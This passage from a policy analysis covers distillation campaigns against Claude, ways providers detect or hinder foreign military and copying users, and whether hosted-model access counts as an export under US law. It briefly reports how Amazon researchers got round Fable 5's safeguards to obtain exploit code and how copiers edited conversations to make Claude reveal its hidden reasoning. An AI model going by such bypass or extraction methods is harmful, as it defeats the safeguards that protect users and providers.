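Call volume appears to be an unreliable sign, because the average number of calls per account, calculated from Anthropic's own figures, differs greatly between campaigns.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Calls | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Under 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
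| Xiaomi, 20 days | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | Under 6 |

Moonshot's accounts averaged six calls a day, which is consistent with ordinary use such as getting help with e-mails. Some accounts may have been much busier, but a rule against heavy use would probably miss most of Moonshot's. Stricter usage limits have the same weakness. A cap of 500 calls a day would have forced Alibaba to use at least 6,000 accounts on its busiest day, but it would have made little difference to Moonshot or Xiaomi. It would also affect legitimate programmers, whose agents can make 500 calls in a morning. A weapons team that wants one working program might never reach the cap.

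Groups of accounts that act together are a better sign, because a large campaign needs many accounts and they tend to share software, payment methods or timing. Copying is also easier to detect than military use because it is more common. If all 24,000 of the fraudulent accounts that Anthropic reported in February were among the invented provider's 100 million, about 19% of the same detector's flags would be correct, instead of 1%.

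### Altered answers

Second, the agencies recommend subtly changing the answers to make them less useful as training data. According to Help Net Security, a provider can limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct information in different ways, vary the style, or move the suspected customer to a weaker model. The provider doesn't tell the customer, because the customer would then look for another way to get access.

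These measures probably vary widely in effect. Shallower reasoning withholds what the copier most wants. Varied but correct reasoning may help the copier, since Li and colleagues deliberately collected up to eight solutions to each question to train their small models. The agencies say that the Chinese companies check the quality of answers for signs of countermeasures, and that their software automatically switches to another route when a provider blocks one. Altered answers may therefore waste some of a copier's time without ending the campaign.

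Providers can also add controlled random noise to their outputs, a technique called differential privacy. Help Net Security notes that stronger differential privacy can make the model less accurate for everyone. A customer who repeats a question and averages *n* answers with independent noise reduces the noise by a factor of √*n*, so 100 repetitions remove 90% of it. Providers therefore need to limit repeated questions for the noise to work well.

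It is unclear how sure a provider should be before it alters an answer. The advisory's summary refers to "suspected" attempts, while Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, says the measure is for high-confidence cases. In the invented example, a provider that altered answers after the detector's first flag would give worse service to about 100 innocent customers for every military one. If it waited for the better review, the ratio would be about one to one.

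Secretly weakening the answers given to a wrongly suspected customer also does harm that is harder to repair than a ban. A banned firm knows what happened and can appeal or go elsewhere, but a firm that doesn't know its answers are weakened may build a product on them. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that behavioural signs can make a large business customer or a company that runs benchmarks look like a copier, and that heavy users may now wonder whether their answers are worse than they should be. The agencies want providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about such changes, but providers can do so only if they recognise which customers are researchers or evaluators.

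Gupta worried that a provider could quietly degrade a foreign army's service. US agencies now recommend much the same technique, though only against suspected copying. Using it against suspected weapons work would be dangerous. Subtly faulty flight code could crash a survey drone onto a road if the user had been wrongly suspected, and even if the suspicion was right, it could send a rocket into the wrong town. A provider can avoid both risks by openly refusing to help.

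Providers can instead limit answers openly. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading AI companies' industry body, reports that most already do this by hiding a model's full reasoning. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also stopped new API accounts from editing the parts of a conversation that come before Claude's encrypted reasoning, because people trying to copy Claude had used such edits to make it reveal that reasoning. Honest developers sometimes edit conversations too, for example to shorten them, but they know about the restriction and can plan around it.

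### Shared intelligence

The third recommendation addresses a gap in detection, since someone who gets guidance code from one provider and a simulator from another may look harmless to both. Providers can compare network addresses, web domains, intermediaries, and the volume and timing of requests without sharing the text of conversations. This protects privacy fairly well, but it works better for cases with shared infrastructure than for cases where the evidence is in what the user asked.

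SecureWorld objects that competing AI companies have no established mechanism for such sharing, and that the agencies don't specify who would organise it or what legal protection the companies would have. The point about legal protection is fair, but the claim about mechanisms is too strong if it means that companies don't share at all, since a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to the Kenyan operation. The sharing that does happen seems to be voluntary.

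ASIS International reports that a White House memo of April 2026 included plans to share information about copying campaigns with AI companies and make it easier for them to coordinate. Lawfare doubted soon afterwards that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, and Alibaba's 151 million calls between May and July support that doubt. In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reported on a proposal to develop such guidance and bring companies together on cyber defence.

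Sharing a list also spreads mistakes. If one provider wrongly lists a small drone company as a military front and the others accept the listing, the company loses access to every leading model at once. A shared list would be safer if each entry included the kind of evidence behind it and each provider checked the entry independently before acting.

### The users nobody caught

Public reports include only users who were detected, so neither Guru and colleagues' accounts nor Anthropic's September cases show what share of military users goes undetected. A provider that reports nothing may have no military users or may not be looking for them.

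Providers probably miss careful military users more often than careless ones. Careless users reveal their employer or ask for something openly forbidden. A disciplined unit that uses a model only to translate and summarise leaves little evidence, especially if the provider stores no text. The published cases therefore probably make military users look more careless than they are.

Providers could make a rough estimate of what they miss with a method that ecologists use to count fish. If two independent ways of searching find some of the same users, the overlap indicates how many users there are:

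total ≈ (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both

Suppose classifiers find 60 military users, outside tips find 20, and five are on both lists. The estimated total is 60 × 20 / 5 = 240 users, of whom the provider has found 75 and missed 165. This estimate would probably be too low, because users careful enough to avoid one kind of detection are likely to avoid the other. Anthropic names the source of some of its leads but doesn't publish how often two sources led to the same user.

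## Whether a call across a border is an export

A provider that finds a foreign military user can close the account under its own terms, but a government has more difficulty forbidding the service by law. Its main tool is export control, which legislators designed for goods, software and technical documents that leave the country, but someone who calls a hosted model receives only an answer. For years US officials treated remote computing as a service, not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department treated it as an export for 18 days, then withdrew its order before any court had ruled on it.

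### A service rather than a shipment

The older view comes from a reply by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) to a company that rented out computing power over the internet. The company had asked whether the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on civilian items with military uses, applied to its business. The bureau said they did not, because the company sent its customers no goods, software or technology. If a customer abroad downloaded the results of a calculation, the customer got the main benefit, so the company did not count as the exporter. The company also did not have to ask about its customers' nationality.

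BIS extended this reasoning twice. In 2011 it decided that a cloud provider needs no export licences for foreign IT staff who can see customers' controlled data, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Another firm, Nixon Peabody (2011), pointed out that BIS had dealt with only a few situations and had left customers responsible for compliance.

The case closest to a hosted model is in the *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The customer sent data to a program on an American server and received the processed data back. BIS found no export of software, so it saw no basis for requiring a licence, even when the customer was a foreign government and the program contained restricted encryption. But it added that "there may be export of technology in this context" and did not explain when.

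That qualification matters more for a hosted model than for the services BIS had in mind. In the 2009 case, the customers brought their own data and the company couldn't see what they were running, so it made sense to say the results were theirs. But a hosted model is the provider's own product, and its answers can contain information the customer never had. The 2009 opinion therefore fits rented chips better than calls to a hosted model.

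### Export, release and deemed export

Under the legal definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export*, an export is any sending or taking of an item out of the United States, in any manner. An item can be a physical product, software or "technology", which here means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. A company that e-mails drawings of a controlled turbine to Germany has exported technology, although nothing went through customs.

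A company can also export without sending anything abroad. If it shows the same drawings to an Indian engineer in Ohio on a temporary visa, it has "released" technology to a foreign person, and the law treats this as an export to India, which lawyers call a deemed export. The law uses the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports*, the rule exempts US citizens, permanent residents and people with certain protected statuses.

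For software, the deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, but not object code, the version that a computer runs and that people can hardly read. The engineer in Ohio can run the turbine company's design program without a licence, but the company may need one to show him the program's source code.

A release also requires that the person learn something about the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that a brief look at an item or potential access alone does not necessarily reveal technology.

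### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted organisations that defend computer networks.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the government (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*).

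On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign staff, access to either model anywhere in the world. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, says the letter included a threat of criminal and civil penalties but no explanation of why the restrictions were necessary.

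According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. According to Gold's CNN report, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, the government held that the technique unlocked abilities on the level of Mythos. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the flaws minor and already known. Anthropic later tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit demonstration, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight could, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model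 from China.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had much to gain from the result. But by its account, the Commerce Department's testers at CAISI agreed that both the original and the improved safeguards were extraordinarily strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. If they are right, the order denied foreigners only what they could get from a model they were free to download. But the administration's complaint was partly about conduct. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's claim that Anthropic had not responded seriously to Amazon's concerns.

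Access came back in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Reddie describes as major US companies and government agencies. The permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed blocked. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, probably because it had few users and the government could approve them by name.

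Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for these and future models. Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but it blocks more harmless programming requests too.

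The Commerce Department can bring the controls back if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane objects that the letter sets no criteria for bringing them back and provides for no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, but its objection seems sound based on the terms it quotes.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick's letter is what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. BIS can use one to tell a single company, without publishing anything, that it now needs a licence for a particular transaction. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions the department relied on.

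Under section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will be used by, or diverted to, the military intelligence services of Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia, Venezuela or a few embargoed countries such as Iran and North Korea. These services include Russia's GRU. The text is in BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*.

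That provision doesn't mention Canada or Japan, yet the order applied to Canadians and Japanese, which is why Harvard Law Review calls the choice of provision odd. The department could answer that "diversion" covers resale through third countries, and that a provider often can't tell a Canadian customer from a Russian officer with a Canadian address. Front companies and resellers make this a real concern, but the same argument would justify restricting nearly any service sold online. Mayer Brown accept that the models' hacking abilities gave the department factual grounds to worry about foreign military intelligence, but find no precedent for a licence requirement that covers every foreign person whatever the country or use.

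The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR. The section lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A leading AI model is a natural candidate, but the definition of technology poses a difficulty. It covers information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not name any such item.

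The government had planned to control model weights under a category of their own in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The chip rule of November 2026 formally rescinded that rule, according to Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026). The Diffusion Rule covered only weights, and Mayer Brown considers the June letter the first time the department treated a model itself as controlled technology.

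The letter was also politically inconsistent with an order President Trump had signed ten days earlier, on 2 June. That order set up voluntary cooperation between AI companies and the government, and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

### What leaves the country when a model answers

Both provisions apply only if giving someone access to a model is an export, a re-export from one foreign country to another, or a transfer within a foreign country. The argument against this is that a customer in Toronto who sends a question receives text but never sees the model's weights, design or code. Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

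The department's best reply is that possession is no longer the only way to obtain a technology, since distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without its weights. Harvard Law Review compares this with the treatment of object code. The deemed-export rule exempts object code, even though a skilled programmer can, with a lot of effort, work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, access to a model shouldn't count as a release just because the model could be distilled.

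The comparison works well for people inside the United States. If anything, it is too cautious, because object code is a complete working program and a person who calls a model receives no program. But the exemption applies only under the deemed-export rule, and a company that sends object code to Toronto has made an ordinary export of software. The comparison therefore helps Anthropic's Canadian employee in San Francisco but is of little use to the customer in Toronto, who has to rely on the 2014 opinion and the fact that she receives no program.

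Unlike reverse engineering, distillation also depends on scale. A programmer can take apart a single copy of a program, whereas Alibaba's campaign against Claude ran to many millions of calls. The department might argue that answers collected on that scale reveal something about the model that no single answer does. That would be a reason to require a licence for bulk collection by a rival developer, but a poor reason to require one for ordinary use, such as a Canadian nurse asking about a drug dose.

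A more promising theory, which Harvard Law Review attributes to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, treats the model's answers as the export, rather than the model. If a model writes guidance code for a ballistic missile and a data centre in Virginia sends it to Yemen, controlled information has left the United States, just as it would if an engineer had e-mailed it. This theory does not require a broader definition of "release", because the user clearly has the answer. BIS's 2014 remark about a possible export of technology is compatible with this reading.

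It would be hard to apply, however. The Bureau of Industry and Security's EAR do not cover information that is already public, and much of what a model writes restates textbooks and open-source code. But a new design that the model puts together from public parts might be controlled. The provider would have to classify thousands of answers a minute, none of which exist until the model writes them. And if the model runs in Frankfurt for a customer in Berlin, the answer may never have been in the United States.

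The theory also doesn't justify the June order, which named two models but didn't specify any kind of answer. Rozenshtein's approach would support a rule against supplying missile designs. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 available to everyone for other requests.

Anthropic had a possible defence in the exemption for published software, since it offered Fable 5 to the general public. The defence looks weaker than the "plausible out" that Harvard Law Review called it, because the exemption requires that the public can get the software and pass it on without restriction. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may copy, fits that requirement much better than one that Anthropic keeps on its own servers. This is awkward for the government, because the law gives it the least power over open-weight models, which it can never recall.

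Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued in the federal court in Washington. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion wanted the judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement. Legion argued that the department had exceeded the export control statute and that Fable's answers were "informational materials", which a separate law on economic sanctions protects.

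The court never decided the case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped it after Anthropic restored access. The order is no longer in effect, but the department has not conceded that it lacked the power to issue it. BIS's three opinions were still on its website in late June.

### A prohibition that needs no export

US law already forbids some calls whether or not they are exports. Section 744.6 of the EAR applies to "US persons", which include American companies (*Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, in eCFR, the government's online edition of the rules, as of August 2026). Without a licence, they may not perform any service that they know may assist a military intelligence body in China, Russia, Iran or the other listed countries. The same restriction applies to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons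 programmes, and to missile programmes in listed countries.

In the 2009 opinion, BIS said that renting out computing power was not an export, but that a company could still break the law if it knew its customer was using the power to design missiles. "Knowledge" includes being aware that such use is highly probable, so a provider could break the law even without proof.

This rule fits a hosted model much better than the idea of an export does. A provider that concludes an account probably belongs to a missile programme has to stop serving it, whether or not the model's answers count as technology. BIS can also tell a company by letter that a particular activity needs a licence under this section. Such a letter could have named the military intelligence services that worried the department, but it could not have covered all foreigners.

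The rule's weakness is that it applies only when the provider knows what its model is being used for. The weapons cell in Yemen did not identify itself, and Anthropic broke no rule of this kind by answering questions whose purpose it didn't know. A provider that stores nothing and investigates nothing will know less, so the rule may place the greatest burden on the companies that investigate most carefully.

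The list of users is also narrow. It covers the intelligence services of armed forces but not civilian agencies such as Russia's foreign intelligence service, which Western governments link to the hackers who used Claude to rebuild their malware. It also leaves out ordinary supply and engineering units of the Chinese army, unless the work concerns the weapons named in the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed wider controls, with a new category of "military-support end users", but the August 2026 text doesn't contain them.

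Sanctions fill part of the gap. The Treasury Department administers them under a different statute, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud-based services. The State Department's rules on military equipment can also forbid assistance that the EAR allow.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been working on a more direct answer since 2024. The House passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act that September, but the Senate let it lapse. The House passed the current version in January 2026.

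The bill would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS may control, alongside exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. According to Latham & Watkins, the term covers a foreign person's use of a network to reach an item under US jurisdiction from somewhere other than the item's location. It applies only if the Commerce Secretary has determined that such use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

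If the bill became law, BIS would no longer need to show that a call "releases" anything. The bill would clearly cover a researcher in Shanghai who runs a program on chips in Malaysia, provided the chips fall under US rules. It would probably also cover a customer in Toronto who calls a model in Virginia, since the weights are an item and she is using them from a distance. The word "access" leaves some room for argument, because someone who queries a model doesn't control the weights the way a tenant controls rented chips.

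The bill would leave BIS to decide which items, countries and users the licence requirement covers, and BIS could choose very broadly or very narrowly. The Senate's version gives some guidance, mentioning the training of AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that violates human rights. These examples are mostly about renting chips to build a model. An army that only asks questions of an existing model would matter to BIS only under the general definition.

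Supporters of the bill have made the June order harder to defend. When the Senate version appeared in December 2025, the Office of Senator Dave McCormick's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) said that the 2018 statute did not explicitly address remote access. Six months later, the department used that statute as though it did. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that BIS currently lacks the power. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has.

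In July, Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave the Remote Access Security Act a meaningful chance of passing, possibly as part of the annual defence bill. The Act had still not cleared the Senate on 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Early in December, congressional leaders agreed to attach three measures on chips and chipmaking equipment to the defence bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* lists all three, and the Act is not among them. The final text of the defence bill was not yet out, so the Act could still be added.

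Critics of such laws worry that they drive away customers. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, describes a 1998 law he voted for that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by selling satellites without American parts. He opposes the three measures in the defence bill and doesn't discuss remote access, but his reasoning applies to it too.

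It may even be stronger for hosted models. A satellite maker needs years to replace an American component, while a software company can often switch to another model in days. Chinese developers also give away the weights of good models. The bill's definition covers any foreign person, so a hospital in Munich would have to wait for BIS's regulations to learn whether it was affected.

The former congressman's evidence about China is less persuasive. He points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. Those chips went to customers in China, where the American and Chinese governments have both limited sales of American chips. Sales in a market that American companies can barely enter don't show that customers in Germany or Japan are switching away from American suppliers, or that they would do so because of a licence rule aimed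 at somebody else.

### China, the European Union and Britain

Other governments have drawn the line in different places. The table compares their rules with the American ones.

| Rule | What it restricts | Whom it is aimed at | Does it cover an ordinary call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order of June 2026, withdrawn | Access to two named models | All foreign nationals | Yes |
| US-persons rule, in force | Any service | Military intelligence and certain weapons programmes | Yes, if the provider knows |
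| Remote Access Security Act, pending | Remote use of items under US jurisdiction | Foreign persons whom BIS selects | Only if BIS decides so |
| China's draft of October 2026 | Sending or deploying listed AI technologies abroad | Foreign recipients | No |
| EU rule on technical assistance, in force | Help with listed dual-use items | Certain weapons programmes, and military uses in embargoed countries | Perhaps, if the provider knows or an authority has told it |

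China's commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through websites, apps and APIs, AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Technology already public is exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk.

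Under the draft, installing a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre would be an export, while answering the Malaysian army's questions from a data centre in China would not. This is close to BIS's position before June 2026. The exemption suits Chinese companies, which want to sell access abroad. It may also suit the state, which can monitor foreign users who depend on servers in China and cut them off. These users need no export licence, but the exemption does not guarantee that their service will continue.

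The EU's Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 covers "technical assistance", a concept that comes closer to what a model does for an army. It includes advice, instruction and passing on working knowledge, including by electronic means. A provider needs a permit to give such assistance with a listed item if an authority has told it that the item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, or for certain military uses in a country under an arms embargo. A provider that learns of such a purpose itself must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a permit.

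If a French company's model helps an engineer in an embargoed country adapt a listed navigation system for a rocket, it does not matter whether the model crossed a border, because advice can be assistance wherever the adviser's computer is. It is unclear whether a program's answer counts as advice from the company that runs it, and the drafters were evidently thinking of human consultants. The regulation also exempts information in the public domain, which raises the same difficulty as the American rule on published technology. Britain's Export Control Order 2008 has a similar control on technical assistance for weapons of mass destruction.

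The European rule and the US-persons rule have the same main limit, which is that both depend on what the provider knows or has been told. But neither requires a provider to cut off a whole country or to find out the nationality of everyone who makes an ordinary request.

### Allies with a revocable service

The June order affected both allies and adversaries. Axios reports that losing the models stunted allied countries' cyber capabilities. European lawmakers spoke of an American "kill switch", and an expert quoted in Cyber Daily's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) expected the decision to have repercussions across the Asia-Pacific region.

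The practical loss was smaller than the reaction suggests. It lasted less than three weeks and involved models that had been on sale for three days. Anthropic's older models kept working, so a defence ministry that already used Claude Opus 4.8 could continue to use it. Governments were alarmed by how easy the decision had been, since it took only one letter, sent on a Friday evening.

Buying from a second American company would not have fully solved the problem. In the same month, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to partners whose names it had shared with the government. There was no export order, so foreign customers had even less to challenge in court. On the day the controls on Anthropic ended, the director of the CIA compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. An official who holds that view will probably want a say in who may use the next advanced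 model.

Running an American model on European soil doesn't help much either. The order covered foreign nationals wherever they were, so Anthropic would have had to obey it in Frankfurt as well as in Virginia. A local data centre shortens delays and protects a customer's text from some foreign access, but it doesn't protect the service as long as a company under US law holds the weights.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller states negotiate guarantees of access, run models on machines they control, keep open-weight models as a reserve, pool resources with their neighbours, and maintain ordinary computer security, which reduces their need for the best models. They consider training a leading model out of reach for nearly all of these states.

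Guarantees of access would be useful to allies but hard to rely on. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved users of Mythos 5 at any time, and a future secretary could treat a promise to an ally the same way unless a treaty or statute prevented it. A modest guarantee, such as thirty days' notice before a cut-off, may be more realistic than a broad one. It would burden the United States little in most cases and would give a hospital or a network defence centre time to move its work. But the United States would be very unlikely to accept a notice requirement that applied in emergencies, when an ally would need it most.

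Contracts between companies can serve some of the same purposes. The law firm Spencer Fane advises customers to ask for prompt notice of any government order, help with moving to another model, and a tested substitute. These terms cannot keep a model running against a US government order, but they determine who pays for the interruption and require someone to test the substitute before it is needed.

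Defenders outside the United States waited longest. The organisations that regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June were American, and on 30 June, when Fable 5 was about to return, Anthropic was still negotiating with the government over access for its international partners.
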